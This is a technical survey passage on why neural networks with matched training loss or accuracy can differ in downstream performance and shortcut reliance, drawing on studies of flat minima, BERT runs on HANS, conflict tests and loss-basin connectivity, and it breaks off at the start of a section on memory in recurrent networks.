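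Elgaar and Amiri suggest an experiment that could separate the effect of difficulty from that of subject matter. It would either sort samples by difficulty within each source of The Pile or keep the mix of sources the same at every stage, so that a model sees code, papers and web pages in constant proportions while the samples from each source get harder.

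## Language models with equal training loss and unequal downstream performance

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found language models with nearly identical losses whose downstream performance (accuracy on other tasks that draw on what they had learned) differed by several percentage points. Matching two runs by loss therefore does not ensure that the networks have made equal progress.

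### Three comparisons at the lowest possible loss

Liu and colleagues trained their models to fill gaps. The training program hides one word of a sentence, and the model gives a probability to every word that could go there. For natural text, nobody knows how low the loss of a perfect model would be. The team therefore generated text from three sources whose true probabilities it could calculate:

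- A random grammar with 200 words produced 20 million sentences. The downstream tasks were to name the grammatical category, out of 50, of a stretch of 32 words (task A), 16 words (task B) or 8 words (task C).
- A hidden Markov model with 100 states produced 10 million sentences. The downstream tasks were to name the hidden state at a given position.
- OPT, a public language model, produced 200 million short sentences from its 2,000 most frequent tokens. One of the downstream tasks was to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

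The lowest possible losses for these sources are 3.196, 3.758 and 1.865. They are above zero because even a perfect model can't be certain of the hidden word. Any loss above the minimum measures how far a model's probabilities are from the true ones. Two models with the same loss can usually assign different probabilities, but at the lowest possible loss both must assign the true ones. Any remaining downstream difference must then come from inside the networks.

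The team used transformers with 2 million to 730 million weights, and recurrent networks for the hidden Markov data. They measured most downstream accuracies with a linear probe, which leaves the trained network unchanged and trains only a simple linear classifier on its representations. A high score means the information is easy to extract from those representations.

In one comparison, downstream accuracy kept rising within a single training run after the loss had converged. The gain was 1.6 points for a 235-million-parameter transformer on the grammar data and 4.0 points for a 67-million-parameter network on the hidden Markov data.

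Another experiment compared ordinary training with adversarial training designed to harm downstream performance. The adversarial training repeatedly fitted a linear classifier to one part of the labeled downstream data, then changed the network so that this classifier did badly on another part, while keeping the ordinary training loss low. Liu and colleagues also tested a "lookup table", an imaginary network whose representation of a sentence is just the list of correct probabilities.

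| Network, on the grammar data | Loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table predicts perfectly but performs worst on downstream tasks. Ordinary training evidently gives a network something that correct predictions don't guarantee, at least in a form that a linear classifier can use.

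The last comparison found that, at nearly the same loss, larger models beat smaller ones by 6.9 points on the grammar data, 4.5 on the hidden Markov data and 2.0 on the OPT data. Larger models have wider layers, so the probe receives more numbers, but randomly compressing the representations to 512 numbers did not change the results.

### What the three gaps have in common with extra training

Accuracy can keep rising within a run after the loss has flattened, so two runs with the same loss may not be equally far along. Suppose run A reaches the lowest possible loss at step 20,000 with 50% downstream accuracy, then gains one percentage point every 4,000 steps. Run B passes through exactly the same states twice as fast. If we stop both at step 30,000, they have the same loss, but A scores 52.5% and B scores 60%, which A would reach at step 60,000. The 7.5-point gap is entirely due to the difference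 in speed.

Extra training time doesn't explain the adversarial result well. On task C, the ordinary network scored 55.7% and the adversarial one 50.2%. That 5.5-point gap is more than three times the 1.6 points that ordinary training gained on the same task after converging, though that gain came with a different optimizer. The two networks also had the same design. The result is good evidence that networks with almost the same predictions can have different representations. But the program that caused the damage used the downstream labels, so the result doesn't show that a change as mild as reordering the data would have such an effect. The two networks' predictions may also differ slightly, because their losses are 0.008 and 0.010 above the minimum.

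The size comparison is harder to interpret. Mao and colleagues found that larger image classifiers learn faster. If the same is true of language models, the larger ones had spent longer at the lowest loss when the team tested them. Some of their advantage could therefore be the same improvement that a single model shows late in training.

### Flatness as a fingerprint

Liu and colleagues propose that the flatness of the minimum accounts for all three gaps. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights raise the loss only a little. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Near a minimum θ, a small change δ gives

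L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ½ δᵀHδ

If δ is random, with variance σ² for each weight, the loss rises on average by ½σ² Tr(H). The trace Tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures in all directions, so a lower trace means a flatter minimum.

Training can drift towards flat minima even when the loss has stopped falling. At a minimum the average gradient is zero, but the gradient from a single batch isn't, because the hidden words remain uncertain. Each step therefore knocks the weights slightly off course. Liu and colleagues show that at the lowest possible loss the covariance of this noise equals H, so the knocks are strongest in the steepest directions. If the minima form a smooth connected surface Γ, and the learning rate η is very small, the net effect is a slow slide along it:

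dθ/dt = −¼ ∇_Γ Tr(H(θ))

Here ∇_Γ is the gradient along the surface, and one unit of t takes 1/η² steps. Halving the learning rate quadruples the number of steps needed for the same movement along the surface, so runs with different learning-rate schedules can differ in flatness at the same loss.

The measurements fit this account. Within single runs, the trace fell and accuracy rose after the loss had converged. The adversarial network had a trace of 19.3, compared with 8.0 for the ordinary one, so the same random change to the weights would raise its loss about 2.4 times as much. Across model sizes on the grammar data, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as probe accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. The team's explanation for the trend across sizes is that a larger network can reproduce any smaller one, so its flattest minimum is at least as flat as the smaller network's.

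Liu and colleagues prove for a toy case that flatness favors one mechanism over another. The training sentences contain equal numbers of left and right brackets, and a one-layer transformer has to restore a hidden bracket. It can reach zero loss with two neurons that count the surplus of left or right brackets, or with many randomly weighted neurons whose contributions are combined to give the right answer. In the random network, large contributions cancel out, which doesn't happen in the flattest solution. A linear classifier trained on the flattest solution with n examples learns to count the surplus in any string, with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.

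Outside this toy case, the evidence is correlational. A difference in flatness alone also doesn't show that two networks use different mechanisms, because rescaling a network's weights can change its flatness without changing what it computes. For example, suppose a neuron outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. Multiplying its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's computation the same but changes the trace used to measure flatness.

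Later tests on larger models have given mixed results. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned two models with 8 billion weights (trained them further for particular tasks) in 224 configurations. Among models tuned with the same method on the same data, those with lower loss did better on the task, and flatness didn't reliably add to what loss predicted. They note that this doesn't refute Liu and colleagues, whose claim concerns transfer to other tasks. On a test of general instruction-following, flatness tracked the ranking of eight checkpoints more closely than loss did (rank correlations of −0.71 and −0.36), but eight checkpoints are too few to settle much. Among nine models before fine-tuning, flatness and quality had a correlation of −0.90. Controlling for model size reduced this to about −0.15, which suggests caution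 about the 2022 size comparison as well.

The directions in which we measure curvature also matter. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) measures curvature only along the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights. That curvature grows as a model trains on more text, whereas Liu and colleagues saw the trace fall. Both findings can be true because the first concerns a single direction during ordinary training and the second concerns all directions after convergence. To interpret a claim that one model is "flatter" than another, we need to know which measure it refers to.

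### How well loss predicts downstream performance

Language models trained on the same real text usually perform similarly downstream when their losses are equal. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded this from the shared curves described earlier, and their paired models show roughly how similar the performance is. After about 8 billion tokens of The Pile, a Llama and a Mamba model both had a loss of 2.75 on that dataset, and their average losses on downstream questions were 4.68 and 4.70. When the training text was educational web pages, both had a loss of 2.90, but their downstream averages were 4.04 and 3.88, and their losses on one set of easy science questions differed by 0.46. The shared curve is good enough for forecasting, but models on it can still differ on particular tasks.

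The relation between loss and benchmark scores also seems to hold when developers repeat or paraphrase a limited supply of text. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models with 14 million to 600 million weights on fresh, repeated or paraphrased text, and found that improvements in loss came with better benchmark scores.

The clearest recent exception is an optimizer add-on. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, start from the fact that pretraining text comes from many sources, each with its own best weights. For a downstream task T, let θ_T be the nearest minimum of the task's own loss. Then

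L_T(θ) = L_T(θ_T) + ½ ‖θ − θ_T‖² · s

where s is the curvature along the line from θ_T to θ. Flatness lowers s. Chen and colleagues try instead to shorten the distance, which they call closeness. An ordinary optimizer adds up the gradients from several small batches, all computed at the same weights. Nexus takes a small step on a copy of the network after each batch and hands the total movement to the ordinary optimizer. This favors weights at which different sources pull in similar directions.

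They trained models with 3 billion weights using AdamW, a standard optimizer, with and without Nexus:

| Run | Pretraining loss | Average downstream loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.606 | 1.633 | 37.1% |
| AdamW, twice as much training | 1.591 | 1.623 | 38.0% |
| AdamW with Nexus | 1.602 | 1.601 | 40.3% |

The middle row makes it unlikely that Nexus did better only because it speeds up training. With twice the training, the AdamW model had a lower pretraining loss than the Nexus model but still did worse downstream. The most striking single result, on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, is less certain. Nexus raised accuracy from 44% to 59%, but under another learning-rate schedule, accuracy was 60% without Nexus and 59% with it. The average over all benchmarks was still 2.4 points higher with Nexus.

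The evidence that Nexus brings the model closer to a minimum of the downstream task is weaker than the evidence for the improvement this closeness is meant to explain. The distance to the nearest GSM8K minimum shrank by less than 3%, and the gradients of the pretraining text and of GSM8K became slightly less alike, although Nexus is designed to make gradients more alike.

Changes in architecture have also produced exceptions. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a model with 64 wide layers had a clearly lower training loss than one with 256 narrow layers but did slightly worse downstream. Mayilvahanan and colleagues mention earlier work in which a model gained layers during training and ended up with a different relation between loss and accuracy. That case is especially relevant to curricula because the change was to the training schedule.

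Weight decay during pretraining can affect how well a language model performs after fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay in five groups of models. In three of the groups, some models with lower pretraining loss did worse after fine-tuning than models with higher loss. A researcher who tests models only before fine-tuning could miss such differences.

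### How to match runs by loss

Both runs need a common evaluation set. Training loss during a curriculum is computed on the current examples, so it can rise just because the examples have become harder. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) found that the model with the best benchmark scores had worse spikes in its training loss than some weaker models.

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where a program rewards a model for correct answers. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) compares curricula that give the model hints. Because more hints bring more reward, the paper tests all the models on the same 200 problems without hints. On this test, the curricula mainly sped up learning, and all four methods had reached broadly similar scores by step 1,200.

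The choice of evaluation set can change the ranking of models. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), rankings by loss on held-out training documents had only 42% agreement with rankings by benchmark score. Other evaluation sets gave 87% to 94% agreement, although the highest figure came from code that the developers selected because it agreed with programming benchmarks. When comparing two curricula, it is safer to choose several evaluation sets in advance and report the results on all of them. Otherwise, a researcher could keep trying sets until the curriculum appeared to have the desired effect.

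Whole curves, like those of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, are more informative than one pair of checkpoints. When Chen and colleagues plotted downstream loss against pretraining loss, AdamW and Muon, a newer optimizer, gave almost identical curves, while Nexus gave a different one. Muon improved downstream accuracy by 2.3 points, but it also lowered pretraining loss by 0.029, and its similarity to AdamW's curve suggests that the lower loss accounts for the gain.

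For each benchmark, *SMELT* (2026) uses 96 ordinary models to fit an S-shaped curve that predicts score from loss. It then measures how far each looped transformer, a design that runs some layers repeatedly, is from the predicted score. The looped models did better than predicted, and their advantage grew with size.

A curve also keeps us from reading too much into small gaps. In *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026), two models with 130 million weights differed by 0.017 in loss, but the one with the lower loss scored slightly lower on seven tasks, averaging 41.7% against 42.0%. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that at 150 million weights, a loss difference of 0.05 corresponds to only one or two points of average accuracy. With models this small, a two-point gap at matched loss could easily be noise, so the comparison needs several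 seeds or a more sensitive measure, such as the loss on the correct answers.

Runs are hard to match where the loss is flat, because the downstream score can keep changing while the loss barely moves. This appears as a near-vertical line on a plot of downstream score against loss. It is better to compare the runs at several losses that both reach while their loss is still falling. If the comparison is between the end points, the slower run should continue until its downstream score has also stopped rising. Even then, the two runs may differ in how long their learning rates stayed high.

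Finally, equal averages can conceal different losses on individual examples. If one model has losses of 1 and 3 on two sentences and another has 3 and 1, both average 2. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, tested whether a change to training alters the relative difficulty of different pieces of text. It leaves relative difficulty unchanged if, for any two tokens d and d′, models θ and θ′ satisfy

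L(θ, d) − L(θ, d′) = L(θ′, d) − L(θ′, d′)

This means one model's loss on every token equals the other's plus a constant. If the average losses are equal, the constant must be zero, and the points in a plot of one model's losses against the other's should lie along the diagonal.

Changing the optimizer barely affected the relative difficulty of different batches of text. Zhang and colleagues divided held-out text into 20,480 batches and found that a model trained with Muon had a loss about 0.07 lower than one trained with Adam on nearly all of them. Moderate changes of architecture gave similar results. But when models were trained on scientific papers or computer code, the difference between their losses and those of a model trained on web pages was never close to constant across batches, even with the same optimizer. These results don't show the effect of training on the same text in a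 different order, but the same plot would work for that comparison. Points well off the diagonal, beyond the scatter between seeds, would show that the order had changed which batches are hard for the model at that level of loss.

Points on the diagonal would be much weaker evidence that the two models share a mechanism. Zhang and colleagues found that the internal activity of models trained with different optimizers grew less alike during training, even while their losses kept the same pattern. They compared the activity neuron by neuron, so some of that divergence may only be a rotation or reordering of the same representation.

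## Text classifiers with equal test accuracy and different shortcuts

Inputs that are rare in the evaluation data barely affect the average loss, but an out-of-distribution test can consist entirely of them. In the best-known example, 100 fine-tuned copies of one language model scored within 1.2 percentage points of each other on ordinary test data, but their scores on one simple kind of sentence ranged from 0% to 66%.

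### Entailment and word overlap

The models had to determine whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. The models learned the task from MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled entailment, contradiction, or neutral (neither).

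A model can recognize many entailments without using grammar if it answers "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. In the example, this shortcut gives the same answer whether the actor or the judge paid. Training on MNLI does little to discourage it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training pairs for which the shortcut gives the right answer and only 261 for which it gives the wrong one. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these with another shortcut, by answering "contradiction" whenever a negation disappears. That leaves 128 pairs from which it could learn that word order matters.

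McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS to detect reliance on word overlap and two narrower shortcuts. The subsequence shortcut treats any unbroken run of words in the premise as entailed, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". The constituent shortcut does the same for any complete grammatical unit, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept". For each shortcut, the team wrote five sentence templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either direction, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis just for being absurd.

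Four models that did well on MNLI mostly scored below 10% on the pairs where a shortcut fails. Random guessing would score 50%.

### One recipe, one hundred results

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen then examined how much these failures vary between runs. They started each of 100 runs from the same pretrained copy of BERT, a language model from Google, with a small untrained classifier on top. They fine-tuned the whole network for three passes through MNLI. The runs differed only in the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples.

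The 100 runs' accuracy on ordinary MNLI test pairs ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. Every run got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs right and the same 526 wrong.

On HANS, the runs differed widely on pairs where the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but doesn't entail it. The examples below have the same form as those in the test.

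| Kind of sentence | Premise | Hypothesis | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The nurse thanked the pilot | The pilot thanked the nurse | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The nurse by the pilot saw the cooks | The cooks saw the pilot | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The nurses called the pilot who the cooks saw | The pilot called the cooks | 9% | 33% | 67% |
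| Conjunction | The nurse saw the pilot and the cook | The pilot saw the cook | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The nurse was helped by the pilot | The nurse helped the pilot | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The average over these five kinds ranged from 5% to 55%. The averages for the other two shortcuts were lower and varied less, from 1% to 14% for subsequences and from 3% to 24% for constituents. But accuracy on one kind of pair among these, such as "Unless the nurses ran, the pilot called the cook" and "The nurses ran", ranged from 14% to 70%.

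Whether the runs appear to differ depends heavily on the choice of test sentences. All 100 runs failed on the passives, so a test made up only of passives would have suggested that the runs had learned the same thing.

The large variation between these runs also makes curricula hard to compare. On swapped subjects and objects, the standard deviation across runs was 17 points, so the difference between two runs of the same recipe has a standard deviation of about 24 points. With n runs per recipe, the standard error of the difference in averages is 17 × √(2/n). If one curriculum raised the average by 10 points, it would take about 23 runs of each recipe to bring the standard error down to 5 points, half the size of the effect. The experiment varied example order and classifier weights together, so we can't tell how much of the spread comes from order alone.

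McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss has many local minima that fit MNLI equally well, and that small chance differences early in training determine which one a run reaches. They didn't test this, but they published the weights of all 100 networks, and other researchers have since examined them.

### Building a test for a particular shortcut

Half of HANS is a conflict test, in which the shortcut and the intended rule give opposite answers for every input. A network that relies on the shortcut scores near zero on this half. If the test merely removed the shortcut, the same network would score about 50% by chance, the same as a network that had learned nothing.

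The other half of HANS, where the shortcut gives the right answer, is just as necessary. Here is what several pure strategies would score on a task with two answers:

| Strategy | Shortcut is right | Shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | 100% | 100% |
| Shortcut | 100% | 0% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |
| Rule on half the inputs, shortcut on the rest | 100% | 50% |
| Always "not entailed" | 0% | 100% |

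A score of 50% on the conflict half could come from guessing or from a mixture of rule and shortcut, and only the score on the other half can show which. In the BERT experiment, every run scored at least 93% on average on the word-overlap pairs that are true entailments, so the middling scores on the conflict pairs didn't come from random guessing.

An artificial task lets the experimenter control how often the shortcut works during training. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers to classify the sum of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 as odd or even. The shortcut was to classify the largest number instead. For 3, 8, 14, 6 and 2, the sum is 33 and the largest number is 14, so the rule gives "odd" and the shortcut gives "even". The conflict test contained 2,048 lists on which the rule and the shortcut disagree.

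They varied the share of training lists for which the shortcut gave the right answer. At 50% it carries no information. They counted a network as having learned the rule if it got every conflict list right at any checkpoint within 15,000 passes through the data. The table gives the share of 30 seeds that succeeded. (An attention head is a component that selects which parts of the input to draw information from.)

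| Network | Shortcut right in 50% of training lists | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

When the shortcut worked in at least 70% of the training lists, one-layer networks typically scored 90% to 100% on lists that fit the shortcut and 1% to 20% on the conflict lists. This gap indicates that they relied on the shortcut. Surprisingly, the two-layer networks did better as the shortcut became more reliable.

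Chou and Hoang propose that a network first learns the shortcut, after which the lists that fit it have almost no loss and contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The lists that contradict the shortcut then dominate the updates. With a 90% share, nine lists fit the shortcut for each one that conflicts with it, so if the fitting lists contribute little, the gradient from the conflicting lists should be roughly nine times as large. The measured ratio was 8.8 in the one-layer, one-head networks and 16.8 in the two-layer, two-head ones. It is less clear why only the deeper networks can use this signal, and depth doesn't always help. On one of the study's four tasks, a one-layer network succeeded in 50% of seeds, while no two-layer network succeeded in more than 27%.

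The timing of the test also matters. In the successful two-layer networks trained with a 90% share, accuracy on the conflict lists first fell towards zero and then rose to 100%. The rise began anywhere from a few hundred to more than 10,000 passes into training, so a researcher who tested only at pass 1,000 would have mistaken some slow learners of the rule for shortcut users. A single test could also miss a later return to the shortcut. With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head networks reached 100% at some checkpoint, but accuracy in 15 of those 21 later fell almost to the level the shortcut would produce.

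These runs have different losses on the whole training set and match only on the lists that fit the shortcut. When 90% of the training lists fit it, a network that follows the shortcut gets about a tenth of all the lists wrong, so its loss should stay above that of a network that has learned the rule. MNLI is a harder case because pairs that contradict word overlap are so rare that they hardly affect the average loss. Chou and Hoang also kept the share of examples that fit the shortcut fixed throughout each run. A curriculum that began with such examples would change that share over time. Their results suggest that this could alter the solution as well as the speed, though they didn't try it.

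### Failing without taking the shortcut

In a task with only two answers, every error on a conflict test matches the shortcut's answer. A robot can fail in more than one way, so a robotics experiment can count shortcut behavior separately from other failures.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) studied models that control a robot using camera images and a written instruction. In one simulated task, a two-armed robot had to put a cube on a mat to its left or right, using the arm on that side. During training, the background was always brown when the instruction was "left" and white when it was "right", so a model could ignore the instruction and go by the background. The test swapped the backgrounds. The team defined the shortcut rate as the percentage of test trials in which the robot attempted the task that matched the background instead of the instruction.

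| Model | Success with familiar pairings | Success with swapped pairings | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 98% | 5% | 0% |
| π₀ | 94% | 0% | 100% |

The two models have almost the same success rates, doing well on familiar pairings and failing on swapped ones. But π₀ always followed the background and SmolVLA never did, so SmolVLA's low score must have another cause. Perhaps the unfamiliar combination disturbed its movements after it had chosen the correct arm. To identify a shortcut, the test therefore has to record which wrong answer the network gave as well as its OOD score.

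Gerigk and colleagues also found that a network can represent a cue without acting on it. Their training method makes the images a less stable guide to the task, which pushes the model to use the instruction. On the cube task, the method reduced π₀'s shortcut rate from 100% to 0% and raised its success on swapped pairings to 62%. Simple classifiers trained on the visual representations of models trained this way could still recover which task the images had accompanied, so finding a shortcut feature in a representation can't replace a conflict test.

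### Why a general OOD score is not enough

Conflict tests take work to build, and the designer has to know the shortcut in advance. It is much easier to test a model on an existing dataset from another source for the same task. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, checked whether this ranks models the same way as targeted tests do.

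One study ranked popular question-answering models in two ways. The models had been trained on SQuAD, a dataset in which each answer is a span of words from a given passage. The first ranking used accuracy on each of five other question-answering datasets. The second used reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing words close to words from the question. Reliance on a shortcut was measured as the drop in a model's accuracy from SQuAD test questions the shortcut can solve to those it can't.

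The agreement between the rankings depended heavily on the dataset. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the rankings from three of the five out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets matched the average shortcut ranking at 0.75 or higher. The ranking from SearchQA reached only 0.25, and the one from NaturalQuestions reached 0.09. Ordinary SQuAD test questions, which are in-distribution, reached 0.70, so using either of those two datasets was much worse than using no OOD data.

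On three of the five datasets, the top model differed from the most robust model in the shortcut ranking. NewsQA was one of them, even though its overall agreement with the shortcut ranking was 0.75. Someone who chose the top model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could end up with one that relied on shortcuts 23% more than the best available model.

One reason is that a new dataset can contain the same shortcuts as the training data. Štefánik and colleagues trained a model on each dataset and found that every model relied to some extent on the same kinds of shortcut. When a shortcut stopped working, accuracy fell by an average of about 3% for the model trained on SQuAD, 15% for TriviaQA and 16% for SearchQA. If a shortcut also works in the test data, relying on it raises the OOD score. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the ranking on TriviaQA agreed best with the shortcut tests.

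A performance gap on a general OOD dataset shows that two training runs with equal loss produce different outputs, but it doesn't show why. One run might rely on a shortcut, or it might handle longer passages or an unfamiliar format less well.

### A large gap from a small difference

Suppose two runs have equal loss, but one scores 0% on a conflict test and the other scores 100%. If the gap holds up across seeds, the two networks compute different functions, since they give different outputs for the same inputs. Both networks could still contain both the shortcut and the rule, in slightly different proportions, so the scores don't show that one contains only the shortcut and the other only the rule.

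Let s(x) be +1 if the shortcut predicts entailment for input x and −1 if it doesn't, and let r(x) be the same for the rule. A network adds the two with weights w and 1 − w:

z(x) = w · s(x) + (1 − w) · r(x)

The network answers "entailment" if z is positive. When the shortcut and the rule agree, z is +1 or −1 regardless of w. On a conflict input with s = +1 and r = −1, z is 2w − 1. With w = 0.55, z is 0.10 and the network gets every such input wrong. With w = 0.45, z is −0.10 and it gets every one right. Accuracy on these inputs therefore differs by 100 percentage points between two networks that have the same two components and whose weights differ by only 0.10.

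Real networks aren't this simple, but the example suggests recording z as well as accuracy. For a language model, z corresponds to the difference between the scores it gives to the two answers. If z is just above zero for one network and just below zero for another, the two probably differ less than their accuracies imply.

Evidence from inside BERT also points towards shared components. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, then searched it for subnetworks by removing attention heads while keeping the predictions as close as possible to the full model's. They repeated the search with 12 random seeds. With half the components removed, the subnetworks stayed within about 3 points of the full model on MNLI, but their accuracy on one kind of HANS sentence ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. With 70% removed, they still scored 74% to 76% on MNLI but failed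 on almost all the conflict pairs.

The same nine heads appeared in every subnetwork, including those that failed on HANS. If the full model had contained separate solutions for the shortcut and the rule, some subnetworks should have had few heads in common. Four of the nine shared heads attend to words that occur in both sentences, as a word-overlap shortcut requires.

Those heads were also essential for the correct answers. Switching off three of them reduced accuracy on examples with swapped subjects and objects from 86.7% to 3.6%, while MNLI accuracy fell only from 83.3% to 80.4%. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model first learns to match words and later adds heads that use the result to work out more complex relations. As HANS accuracy rose during training, so did the number of components needed to reproduce it, which is more consistent with the model building on an existing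 mechanism than switching to a new one.

On this account, a BERT run that fails on HANS may have part of the mechanism of a run that passes. Whether the two mechanisms count as different depends on the level of description, because the full procedures differ but one contains most of the other's parts. But the subnetworks all came from a single fine-tuned model, so the experiment doesn't show that separately trained runs share components this way. Bhaskar and colleagues found similar results in two other models of that generation, RoBERTa and GPT-2, but caution that models with more than 7 billion weights may learn differently.

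### A different path or an earlier point on the same one

The failing runs might also have needed more training. Bhaskar and colleagues saw MNLI accuracy level off early, while HANS accuracy started to rise much later. Their model reached 86.7% on swapped subjects and objects, compared with 66% for the best of the 100 earlier runs after three passes through the training data. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) also reports that reliance on word overlap falls gradually as fine-tuning continues, with a few exceptions, and is lower in larger models. Two runs with equal MNLI accuracy could therefore be at different stages of the same training process. Plotting OOD score against loss for all checkpoints from both runs can rule this out if the runs lie on different curves.

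In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) made plots of this kind with ordinary accuracy instead of loss. They compared ordinary classifiers, which predict a label from an input, with generative classifiers, which estimate how probable the input is under each label and choose the label that makes it most probable. For datasets with a known misleading feature, they used accuracy on the worst-scoring group of inputs as the OOD score.

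| Dataset | Ordinary classifier: accuracy | Ordinary: worst group | Generative classifier: accuracy | Generative: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird photographs) | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair color in portraits) | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier's advantage on the worst group was largest on Waterbirds, at 47 points, but this gap is the weakest evidence that it followed a different path from the ordinary classifiers. It was also more accurate overall, and its checkpoints fell on the same trend line as theirs. On CelebA and CivilComments, its advantage was smaller, but it did better on the worst group than ordinary classifiers with the same overall accuracy, so it lay on a different line.

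As with the earlier curves, models on the same line on Waterbirds can work by different mechanisms. The generative classifier is a diffusion model, which scores each label by how well it can remove artificial noise from the image when given that label. The ordinary classifiers are residual networks that compute a label directly.

Such a plot helps little with the BERT runs once MNLI accuracy has leveled off, because HANS accuracy can keep rising while the loss barely changes. To find out whether the runs with low HANS accuracy catch up, one would have to train them for longer.

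Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked at this question through the geometry of the loss. Given two networks with weights θ_A and θ_B, they measured the loss at points on the straight line between them:

θ = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1

If the loss stays low along the whole path between two networks, they lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. Among the 100 BERT networks, pairs in which both networks did well on word-overlap conflicts were connected in this way, and so were pairs in which both did badly. The loss usually rose between a network that did well and one that did badly. The team looked for reorderings of neurons that would remove these barriers and found none. Flatness was a poor predictor of the HANS score.

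Juneja and colleagues tested whether more training would move a network from one basin to the other by following BERT models fine-tuned on another task, judging whether two questions are paraphrases. Models near the boundary between the groups sometimes drifted towards the better one, while models in the middle of the worse group moved further into it. This is good evidence against the idea that every failing run just needs more training, although it comes from a different task and covers only the amount of training they ran.

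Separate basins don't prove that networks use different mechanisms. Behavior changed gradually across the groups, and networks near the boundary of the better group behaved a little more like those in the worse one. Some points between two low-scoring networks in weight space had a lower loss on the HANS conflicts than either network, so a single basin contains solutions of varying quality. The groups also differed slightly in ordinary MNLI accuracy, so they weren't perfectly matched.

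### Equal scores with different errors

Networks with similar out-of-distribution scores can fail on different inputs. One subnetwork that Bhaskar and colleagues extracted scored 41.4% on swapped subjects and objects and 18.0% on clauses that begin with "if". Another scored 19.5% and 50.2%. Their averages over the two kinds of input, about 30% and 35%, differ by only 5 points, although their scores on each kind differ by more than 20.

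Juneja and colleagues found that BERT networks in the larger of two basins tended to rely on the constituent shortcut, which requires some knowledge of grammar, but not on the word-overlap shortcut. Networks in the smaller basin tended to do the reverse. A network can therefore be called "generalizing" or "shortcut-using" only relative to a particular test. When comparing two runs, it is better to report accuracy on each kind of sentence separately, and to count how often the runs give the same answer to the same input, than to compare average accuracy.

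Even complete agreement on a conflict test doesn't rule out other shortcuts, because the test's inputs separate the intended rule from only one alternative, and a network can avoid that alternative in more than one way. A model that learned to answer "not entailed" whenever the premise contains the word "if" would pass HANS's conflict pairs with "if" without understanding conditionals, but would fail on "If the artist slept, the actor ran, and the artist did sleep". Tests that extend the task, such as those that make a network remember something for longer than it did in training, have the same problem.

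## Recurrent networks taught memory tasks by different curricula

The natural out-of-distribution test for a network trained to remember something is a longer delay. In *Understanding and Controlling Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Haviv, Rivkind and Barak (2019) taught networks the same memory task by two curricula. The networks had similar accuracy at the delays used in training, but one curriculum gave much better memory at delays up to 50 times as long. The researchers also found a property of the networks' internal dynamics that predicts which memories last, and showed that changing this property changes the memory.

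### Hidden states, fixed points and slow points

A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. At every step it computes a new hidden state from the old one and the current input:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), I(t))

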